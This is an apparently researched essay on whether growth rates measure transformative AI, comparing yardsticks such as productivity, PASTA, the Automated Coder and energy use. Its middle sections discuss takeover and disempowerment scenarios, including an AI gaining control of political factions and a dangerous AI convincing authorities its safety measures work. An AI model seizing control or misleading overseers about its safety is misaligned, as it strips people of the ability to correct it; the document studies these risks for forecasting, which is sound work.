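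Some forecasts of explosive growth include a collapse in employment. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* describes one called *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, but real output grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. The newsletter dismisses the economics as absurd. If this did happen, most people's living standards would depend on ownership and taxes, but growth would be much the same under any arrangement.

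### Who holds power

Davidson defends national output as a measure of AI's impact partly because it correlates with military power. World output adds all countries together, so it doesn't show how that power is divided between them. Suppose the world consists of two countries that each produce 50. After the same ten-year boom, they might each produce about 689, or one might still produce 50 and the other about 1,329, nearly 27 times as much. In the second case, the richer country could spend more on its army than its neighbour's entire output while using less than 4% of its own.

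National figures would show that imbalance, but not who governs each country. Two countries could have the same output every year while one holds free elections and the other uses AI to identify every dissident. Because the surveillance would hardly affect output, a growth test is poorly suited to Karnofsky's route to transformative AI through AI-centred weapons and surveillance.

A large economy also doesn't guarantee its people influence. When a state's tax revenue came from millions of workers, they could threaten it with a general strike. If the revenue came from a few data centres instead, that power would belong to whoever could switch them off.

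### Whether people stay in control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose control of a growing economy. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain rich but their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford necessities even though the world looks wealthy, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Entertainment and other things that mostly take thinking to produce might still be cheap.

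Consumer spending makes up about 70% of output in the United States, so what people want has a large effect on what the economy produces. In one imagined world, it stays at 70% through the ten-year boom and rises from 70 to about 965. In another, it only triples, to 210. That is 15% of output, and AI systems direct the other 85% into computing projects that people neither chose nor understand. Everyone in the second world is three times as rich as before, and output is the same as in the first. (Some AI activity might escape the accounts altogether, as on Korinek's two islands, but here it all counts.)

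Kulveit and colleagues think that firms would hand decisions over to AI systems because competitors that did so would be faster and cheaper than firms that kept a person in charge of each decision. They doubt close supervision would solve this, since the systems would do too much work too quickly for people to follow.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is fair to question, because people who were losing their jobs or political influence might disrupt the companies responsible. A serious enough disruption would slow both AI and economic growth, so uninterrupted rapid growth alongside a gradual loss of human control is only one of several possibilities.

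### Losing influence before growth rises

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that forecasters concerned with risk should care about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. This loss could happen gradually over years, and the decisive part might come well before any visible catastrophe.

His argument compares two delays. Faster growth happens some time after AI gains the abilities that the economy needs. A point of no return happens some time after AI gains the abilities that would cause one. The two dates coincide only if

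A₁ + D₁ = A₂ + D₂

where A₁ is the year in which AI can speed up the economy and D₁ is the delay before growth rises. A₂ and D₂ are the corresponding year and delay for the point of no return. Suppose economically powerful AI appears in 2035 and takes six years to affect growth, while AI that is very good at politics appears in 2036 and takes two years to gain control. The point of no return then comes in 2038 and faster growth in 2041. Kokotajlo thinks that anyone who expects the dates to match has to explain why both the abilities and the delays would be so similar.

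He gives several reasons why control might be lost first:

- *Cost.* To replace millions of workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are. A single AI that guides a political faction could be worth a million dollars a day.
- *Speed.* AI might take several years to raise world output, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two.
- *Weak opposition.* A dangerous AI might need only to persuade the authorities that its safety measures worked, which many respected people might already believe.
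- *Persuasion.* AI tools could damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer agree on how to deal with the risks.

One objection is that AI can be useful in the economy in far more ways than it can seize control of it, so growth should rise at least somewhat before a takeover. Kokotajlo replies that AI might have to do an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, to speed up growth, and that by then it might also be able to cause a point of no return. But faster growth might be a warning sign before then. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, American growth reaches 5.4% when AI does only 12% of the economy's tasks, though this happens within a few years, which leaves little time to respond.

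Kokotajlo uses the European conquest of much of the world as a historical comparison. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution is usually dated from around 1760, and he places the marked rise in world growth around 1850. So people in the conquered regions had lost most of their ability to change the outcome while world output still seemed to be on its old path.

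One commenter disputed that last step. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. World population growth also roughly doubled, from 0.09% to 0.18% a year. Someone watching the leading countries could therefore have seen something unusual happening. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced country is a better guide than world output. He also came to think the industrial revolution was weaker evidence for a wide gap between growth and the loss of control.

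He was cautious in his original essay too. He warned against relying heavily on historical analogies, since other cases might fit as well or better. He also didn't claim that the point of no return would probably come before growth rises, since it could come at the same time or years later. He concluded only that output is loosely connected to what matters for risk, and the doubts about 1700 don't undermine that. Even a small chance of losing control before growth rises is a reason not to wait for growth figures before acting.

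### Whether the change is good or bad

Growth also leaves out the direction of a change. War-making capacity, for example, goes up on Muehlhauser's chart when people get better at killing one another. Counting that capacity as empowerment did little harm for most of the last two centuries, because the same advances also gave people fertilisers, aircraft and medicines. But two worlds with the same output could put their best technology to very different uses. If one spent a third of its output on curing diseases and the other spent a third on an arms race, both kinds of spending would count equally.

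Some bad outcomes would at least lower output. Muehlhauser looked for a disaster in recorded history that set humanity back as much as the industrial revolution advanced it, and found none. By his estimates, the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed nearly 10% of the world's population without a lasting effect on the trend. He guesses that he would start to worry seriously about a permanent reversal if a disaster killed 15%. Such a disaster would show up as a collapse in output, but a forecaster watching for a tenfold rise in growth would record no transformation.

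Muehlhauser suggests that authoritarian rule over the whole world could do enough damage to count as a reversal, even without mass death. Economic growth might continue as before under such rule, or even speed up.

Danger is harder still to see in the figures, because a risk leaves no trace in output until it goes wrong. Take two worlds that both grow by 30% a year for 20 years. In one, AI is safe. In the other, it has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that ends civilisation. The chance of getting through all 20 years in the second world is

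0.98^20 ≈ 67%

If a world runs a one-in-three risk of losing everything and is lucky enough to escape, its growth figures will be the same as those of an otherwise identical world that never took the risk.

### Slow growth and lasting change

All these examples involve fast growth or a sudden loss of control. The scenario that Karnofsky's reader raised in 2021 involves neither. In it, output grows by only 1% a year for 150 years while AI gradually changes people's values or locks them in.

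The reader thought that even fully automated science could arrive this way. Scientists of the past might say that computers and instruments already do most of what they once did by hand. Machines could go from doing 90% of scientific work to 99% over several years while the economy grew at its usual rate.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites Ian Morris's remark that another century of average world growth, at 3.5% a year, already implies a transformed economy. Output would rise about 31-fold. An economist can therefore expect huge changes from AI without expecting fast growth soon. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones, who co-wrote the weak-link forecasts, says AI is probably "the most transformative technology of the modern era" but expects it to add only modestly to growth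 in the medium term.

Judging AI by its capacity to cause growth doesn't answer the objection. In the slow world, nobody is holding the technology back, so the growth it could cause is the same as the growth people observe.

How much the objection matters depends on what the forecast is for. A change spread over 150 years leaves time for elections, court cases and new research, so a funder deciding what is urgent can reasonably give it less weight. Growth is a much worse measure of how important such a change is, because values that become fixed slowly are just as hard to change as values that become fixed quickly. Slow changes may also be harder to resist, because people have no obvious reason to act in any single year.

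### Why forecasters still use growth

Most people who ask about AI and growth care about more than output. Trammell, who has studied the question for years, wrote in February 2025 that some people use forecasts of AI's effect on growth as a proxy for whether AI could upset the balance of power between countries, threaten human survival or lock in a very good future. He believes this was a main reason for Open Philanthropy's work on growth and for several surveys of economists, including one he was helping the Forecasting Research Institute prepare.

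He thinks the practice makes some sense. An economist can model how much AI would raise growth under ideal conditions, in which people use it freely and no war or disaster intervenes. Nobody has a comparable model of AI's effect on "the value of the future". He also thinks growth and the value of the future are not totally unrelated, though he used to believe and argue that they were much more closely linked than he now thinks.

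An example with invented numbers shows what a looser link costs. Suppose AI that could raise growth tenfold has a 50% chance of endangering humanity, and less capable AI has a 10% chance. New evidence raises a forecaster's probability of the more capable AI from 20% to 40%. The overall chance of danger rises from

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

to

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

Now suppose the link is weaker, with a 30% chance of danger from the more capable AI and 20% from the less capable. The same evidence about growth raises the overall chance of danger only from 22% to 24%. The growth forecast is as good as before, but only a quarter as useful for estimating danger.

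If AI could raise economic growth tenfold, it could probably do most human jobs, including many in governments, armies and research laboratories. That capacity would therefore be good evidence that power and control are at stake, but its absence would be much weaker evidence that they are safe, because an AI might need only a few of the abilities those jobs require to do lasting harm.

Trammell's worry about choosing the wrong measure is partly practical. If AI makes the world change faster than parliaments can act, he thinks governments should agree on some responses in advance. A country might pass a basic income that grows only once owners of capital receive more than 80% of all income. Such a law would distinguish the world in which workers' pay rose to 827 from the one in which it fell to 41, whereas a law that took effect when growth reached 30% would treat them alike.

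Historians face a similar choice. *The Pursuit of Well-Being* argues that measures of material wealth alone are narrow and often misleading, and that historians should also consider lifespan, mental capabilities, security and a say in government. It concedes that evidence on these may not exist for much of history, which helps explain why forecasters who want a long record keep using output.

### Three levels of transformation

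Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone try to describe transformation along more than one dimension. They think every transformation involves *practically irreversible* change, which no motivated group could undo even with the knowledge and resources to try. Getting rid of electricity, for instance, would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. Transformations differ in *breadth*, or how many parts of life they affect, and in *extremity*, or how large the changes are. They use these ideas to define three levels of transformation.

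| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one area such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to change measures of human well-being radically, or to reverse trends that had seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

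On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, the radical level corresponds to what Karnofsky and Cotra call transformative AI. A widespread rise in productivity is a sign of the middle level, so output is one indicator among several. AI used for surveillance or weapons has a place on the scale even if it adds nothing to growth. The radical level also covers reversals, so a worldwide collapse of democracy could qualify.

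The scheme still loses information. For practical reasons, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concentrate on cases where breadth and extremity increase together, which reduces the two dimensions to a single scale on which an extreme change in one area is hard to place. They put surveillance at the narrow level but acknowledge that it could have much wider effects if it led to lasting authoritarian rule. The levels also don't show who gains or whether the change is good.

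The levels are also harder to score than a growth rate. Two judges could disagree about whether the same AI system's effects were reversible or which aspects of life were "most important". Using the levels would let forecasters better describe what they care about, but they would lose some of the agreement that makes published figures useful.

### Where a growth test goes wrong

A growth test gives a *false positive* when growth rises tenfold without the change it is supposed to indicate, and a *false negative* when that change happens without the growth. The table uses 30% as the threshold and shows whether Cotra's approach, which judges AI by the growth it *could* cause, would avoid each mistake.

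| Imagined world | Observed growth | What happens to people | Error | Does judging capacity avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world rebuilds after a disaster | 30% | Life returns to what it was | False positive | Yes, since AI did not cause the growth |
| Firms build vast data centres for AI that proves useless | 30% | Little changes once the building stops | False positive | Yes |
| AI causes a boom, but workers' share of income falls to 3% | 30% | Workers become poorer | False positive, if growth is meant to show that people are better off | No |
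| A government keeps powerful AI for its armed forces and dominates its rivals | 3% | Power shifts permanently | False negative | Yes, if the AI could have raised growth tenfold |
| A very expensive AI gains lasting influence over major governments | 3% | People lose control | False negative | No, since few firms could use it profitably |
| AI surveillance makes a dictatorship permanent | 3% | Citizens lose their freedom for good | False negative | No |
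| AI slowly fixes one set of values in place over 150 years | 1% | Later generations cannot change course | False negative | No |
| AI creates new goods that people prefer but that improve slowly, as in Trammell's examples | 1.5% | People become much better off | False negative | No |

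## Other yardsticks compared on the same three tests

The mistakes in that table are a reason to give up the growth test only if some other measure does better. Forecasters have proposed several measures that track AI's effects on the economy, what AI can do, or the resources it uses. The same three tests apply to each: whether it is neutral about mechanism, whether people can compare it with the distant past, and whether anyone can check it.

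### Productivity growth of three to five times the average

The closest alternative to output growth is growth in total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given labour and capital. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), who had earlier used Karnofsky's definition, use this measure in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they count AI as transformative if it raises productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. It might do so by making new goods and production methods possible, by making mental work abundant, or through new kinds of organisation.

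Total factor productivity is the A in the production function, and nobody observes it directly. Economists take the growth of real output and subtract whatever extra machines and workers can explain:

growth of A = growth of Y − α × growth of K − (1 − α) × growth of L

If output and capital both grow by 3%, labour grows by 1% and α is one third, productivity growth is 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%.

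The Forecasting Research Institute puts American productivity growth after the Second World War at about 2% a year, so the threshold would be 6–10%. If capital grows as fast as output and the number of workers stays the same, that corresponds to output growth of 9–15%, much lower than Cotra's threshold. The threshold also depends on which years are averaged. In the additive account of productivity by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, three times the American growth rate in 1947 is 7.5%, but three times the rate sixty years later is only 3%. The yearly gain also more than tripled around 1930, so the lower end of the range may be within past experience.

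Economists need figures for capital and hours worked to calculate productivity, and the American series in that study begins in 1890, too late to cover the start of the industrial revolution, let alone the agricultural one. Recent figures are easy to find, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes output per hour every quarter. But RAND notes that growth in output per hour also includes gains from better-qualified workers and more capital per worker, which economists have to remove.

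Subtracting capital causes a more serious problem. *AI and the Economy* (2026) distinguishes between firms accumulating AI as another form of capital and firms using AI to get more out of the workers and machines they already have. Only the second raises total factor productivity. Yet in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, output can grow by 30% a year with no improvement in technology, because people keep building machines and AI workers. If statisticians counted the AI workers as capital, inputs and output would both grow by 30%, so measured productivity growth would be zero and the economy would fail this test despite passing Cotra's.

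Productivity can also fall at first. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites work by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who argued that productivity may be weak when a general purpose technology first arrives, because firms have to reorganise before they gain anything. If a firm with 100 workers moves five of them from making products to redesigning how everyone works, its output might fall by 5% while its inputs stay the same.

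The figures so far are far below the threshold. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the American think tank EIG, discusses a rise in American productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year. If this lasted a decade, income per person would be 7% higher than otherwise. The rise began when investment in AI was still small, and around the time the pandemic led more people to change jobs and start businesses. EIG thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the faster growth lasts.

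Productivity growth is calculated from real output, so it has the same averaging problem. In Trammell's example, a new good slows output growth to 1.5% a year. If the workforce stayed the same, measured productivity growth would also be 1.5%.

### PASTA

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky described a kind of AI that he thought could be transformative. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA can do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology. It could be a single system or a collection of systems, where some might design experiments, others might judge whether a result is original and correct, and others might manage the work.

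Holden Karnofsky hoped that the term PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", would avoid the baggage of the debate over artificial general intelligence. He thought something narrower would be enough to make this the most important century in history. PASTA systems could copy themselves and look for cheaper ways to run the copies. This would restore the feedback loop that growth theorists describe, in which new ideas lead to more researchers, who then produce more ideas.

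PASTA resembles the AI scientist in Karnofsky's 2016 definition, except that its discoveries don't have to drive a transition as large as the industrial revolution. An observer could therefore in principle recognise PASTA on the day it was finished, but meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that anything large will follow.

The reader who had criticised Karnofsky's other definitions objected to this gap, saying that automating the work needed to "speed up" science could mean making it slightly faster or a thousand times faster. Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make science dramatically faster than it has ever been. He granted that this was not self-evident and that his posts hadn't tightly proved it.

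The size of the speed-up depends on how much research time is spent waiting. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes work by economist Ben Jones, who argues that physical experiments and regulatory approval would limit the pace of innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four of thinking and working and six of waiting for patients' results. If AI reduced the four years to nothing, drugs would arrive 10/6, or about 1.7, times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would be possible only if waiting took no more than one of the ten years.

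PASTA is neutral about the AI's design but covers only its effects on science and technology. It has no historical series, and there is no agreed scale for measuring progress toward it. Karnofsky recalls in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that one AI researcher called a new result huge while another called it minor. The order in which AI acquires abilities is also a poor guide to how far it has to go, since computers beat the best human chess players long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats.

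### The Automated Coder

The *Automated Coder*, a milestone on the way to automating research, concerns only software. Kokotajlo (2026) describes it in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, tries to predict when it will be reached. An AI company has reached it when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

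This milestone is less demanding than it may sound, because it compares AI alone with people alone, and AI can be the more productive of the two while people are still very useful. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software a month with engineers and AI together, 25 with AI alone and 20 with engineers alone. It would rather keep the AI than the engineers, so it has passed the milestone, although dismissing the engineers would cut its output by three quarters.

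Companies are unlikely to face the choice, so outsiders would have to trust what a company says it would do. Cotra's condition about profitable use raises a similar problem.

The group's forecasts rely heavily on *time horizons*, published by the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. In April 2026 Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks lasting a year. He had previously said three years, and lowered the figure because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He expected time horizons to be doubling every four months. In May the best measured figure was 3.1 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant, the remaining time is

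log₂(2,000 / 3.1) × 4 months ≈ 37 months

That gives a date in mid-2029, and requiring three years would add about six months. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The group has since moved its dates slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The dates depend on whether the doublings speed up. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the parameter that governs this, one of 33 in the group's model, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

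This yardstick is the least neutral about how AI would transform the world. It is useful mainly to people who expect AI to start by speeding up AI research. For them, its big advantage is that its threshold would be reached early, perhaps before the point of no return that worried Kokotajlo.

### Beating professionals at office work

A broader ability test comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and superforecasters in April and May. It sets two conditions for a commercially available system:

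- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, the AI can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

AI is compared with how well people performed in 2025, so the target doesn't rise as people get better with AI's help. The cost condition is generous. If an accountant costs $60 an hour, an AI that costs $300 can pass, although many firms would have no reason to use it. But the word "every" means that a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the milestone for years after AI had taken over most office work. On Google DeepMind's scale of AI ability, beating 90% of skilled adults is "expert" performance. Convergence Analysis, a research group, notes that DeepMind thinks rapid social change might begin one level lower, when a general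 system outperforms half of skilled adults.

Counting tasks also brings back a version of the averaging problem. If a job consists of ten tasks and AI does nine of them better than a professional, it passes. If someone divides the remaining task into three, AI does nine out of twelve, or 75%, and fails, even though neither the AI nor the job has changed.

No agency measures any of this, so the survey counts the milestone as reached once more than half the panel agrees that such AI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance by 2050 at 40%. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

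Forecasting how people will vote partly means predicting what the voters will think, and such forecasts are easy to misreport. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error involving this kind of question in an earlier report from the same panel. The institute revised that report. Even the 2026 report gives a different milestone in a footnote, in which AI outperforms the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

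Small changes in wording can greatly change survey forecasts. Karnofsky describes a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers in which the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was about 2061. When the organisers asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, the median was about 2138, almost 80 years later, even though the two events should come close together.

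### Energy and computing power

Physical measures do not depend on votes or prices. A 2024 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggests tracking the computation, electricity and raw materials that AI uses. A kilowatt-hour in a steelworks and one in a data centre are the same amount of energy whatever they cost, so analysts can add them up without weighting them by shares of spending.

Total energy use does well on all three tests. Using it requires no assumption about AI's design, people can meter it, and Ian Morris's estimates of energy captured per person go back thousands of years. It would also show growth that might not appear in output. On Korinek's two islands, human output hardly rises, but the AIs' growing demand for energy would be obvious.

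The weakness of energy use as a yardstick is that it measures what AI consumes, which is only loosely connected to AI's effects. If AI did eight times as much work on chips that were eight times as efficient, its electricity use wouldn't change. Electricity use can also soar because companies build data centres for AI that proves useless. *The Agentic Economy* treats data-centre demand as a precondition for deeper economic change, not as proof of growth.

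Computing power is a closer measure of AI's work, but it is a poor way to detect a transformation. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives its historical growth as 20–30% a year, so a forecaster who applied Cotra's threshold to it would have declared a transformation decades ago. The paper also lists energy supply, cooling and grid quality as limits on AI, so electricity use might stop rising just when demand for AI was highest.

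### Earlier signals need stronger assumptions

Karnofsky compares his kind of forecasting to watching a thermometer in a pan of water. The water has warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit and will boil at 212, though it isn't bubbling yet. The thermometer gives an early warning only because people know the boiling point, and nobody knows how much coding ability or computing power would transform the economy.

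A forecaster who treats the Automated Coder as a sign of coming growth has to assume that automated coding would speed up AI research, that this research would produce AI able to do most jobs, that firms would use it, and that nothing else would hold output back. If each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Someone who waits for productivity to rise can skip most of these assumptions, because firms would already be using the AI, but by then there may be little time to respond.

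Financial markets might give a signal before either, since share prices and interest rates partly reflect what investors expect. Those expectations may be wrong, though.

Experts don't always expect AI to pass an ability test before it has a large impact. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, they also rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35% chance to the top two levels, whose examples are agriculture and the rise of humans. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance that AI will reach the occupational milestone, outperforming professionals in every office job, by 2039. Comparing an average with medians is rough, but many of the experts seem to think AI could match agriculture in importance before it reaches that milestone.

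The table compares the yardsticks, with world output for reference.

| Yardstick | Neutral about mechanism | Comparable with history | Checkable | Calculated from real output | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold rise in world growth | Mostly, for effects that pass through markets | Yes, with poor early figures | Observed growth yes, capacity no | Yes | Late |
| Productivity growth of three to five times the average | Mostly, but can miss AI that only adds capital | Only since the late 19th century | Yes, though AI's contribution is disputed | Yes | Late, perhaps after a dip |
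| PASTA | On design, but limited to science and technology | No | No agreed test | No | Before most of the growth |
| Automated Coder | No, limited to software | No | Only by asking what a company would do | No | Early |
| 90th-percentile professional | On design, but limited to non-physical work | Only with 2025 | By a panel's vote | No | Uncertain, since one occupation can delay it |
| Energy and computing power | Yes | Energy yes, computing only recently | Totals yes, AI's share less easily | No | Early, with many false alarms |

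Only world output and total energy use have records long enough to compare AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The ability tests don't average across different goods, but they depend more on judgement.

### Using several indicators together

Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that any single indicator has a sharp threshold beyond which AI counts as transformative. They propose watching many indicators, including workers' share of income, wages, the emergence of new industries and gaps between countries.

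One advantage of using several measures is that they can reveal changes that growth alone would miss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of very rapid AI progress, economists forecast American growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 7% at the top of their 80% range. But they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55%, and the richest tenth to own 80% of the country's wealth.

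Combining indicators can also reduce errors, depending on the rule used. Suppose two indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 30% chance of missing a real transformation, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Either indicator alone | 10% | 30% |
| Both must signal | 1% | 51% |
| At least one must signal | 19% | 9% |

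A funder who fears acting too late might prefer the bottom row, while a government about to impose expensive emergency measures might prefer the middle one. Neither rule helps much if the two measures' errors come from the same source. Output growth and productivity growth would be a bad pair because a new good that lowers one average also lowers the other. Output and energy use would be a better pair.

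The main argument against a long list is that it gives forecasters too much freedom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name 19 indicators in seven groups. If each independently had a 5% chance of moving sharply in a given year for reasons unrelated to AI, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. A forecaster who could choose the indicator afterwards could therefore claim a transformation in most years, while one who expected nothing to happen could always point to the indicators that hadn't moved.

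Merging the indicators into one index would remove that freedom, but somebody would have to decide how many points of growth are worth a point of workers' share of income. The index would also hide the same differences between worlds that a single total hides. It would be better to forecast each indicator separately, with its threshold and source fixed in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's economists did something close to this when they gave separate figures for growth, productivity and employment in 2030 and 2050. If growth stays ordinary while employment collapses, their forecasts will show who expected that combination.
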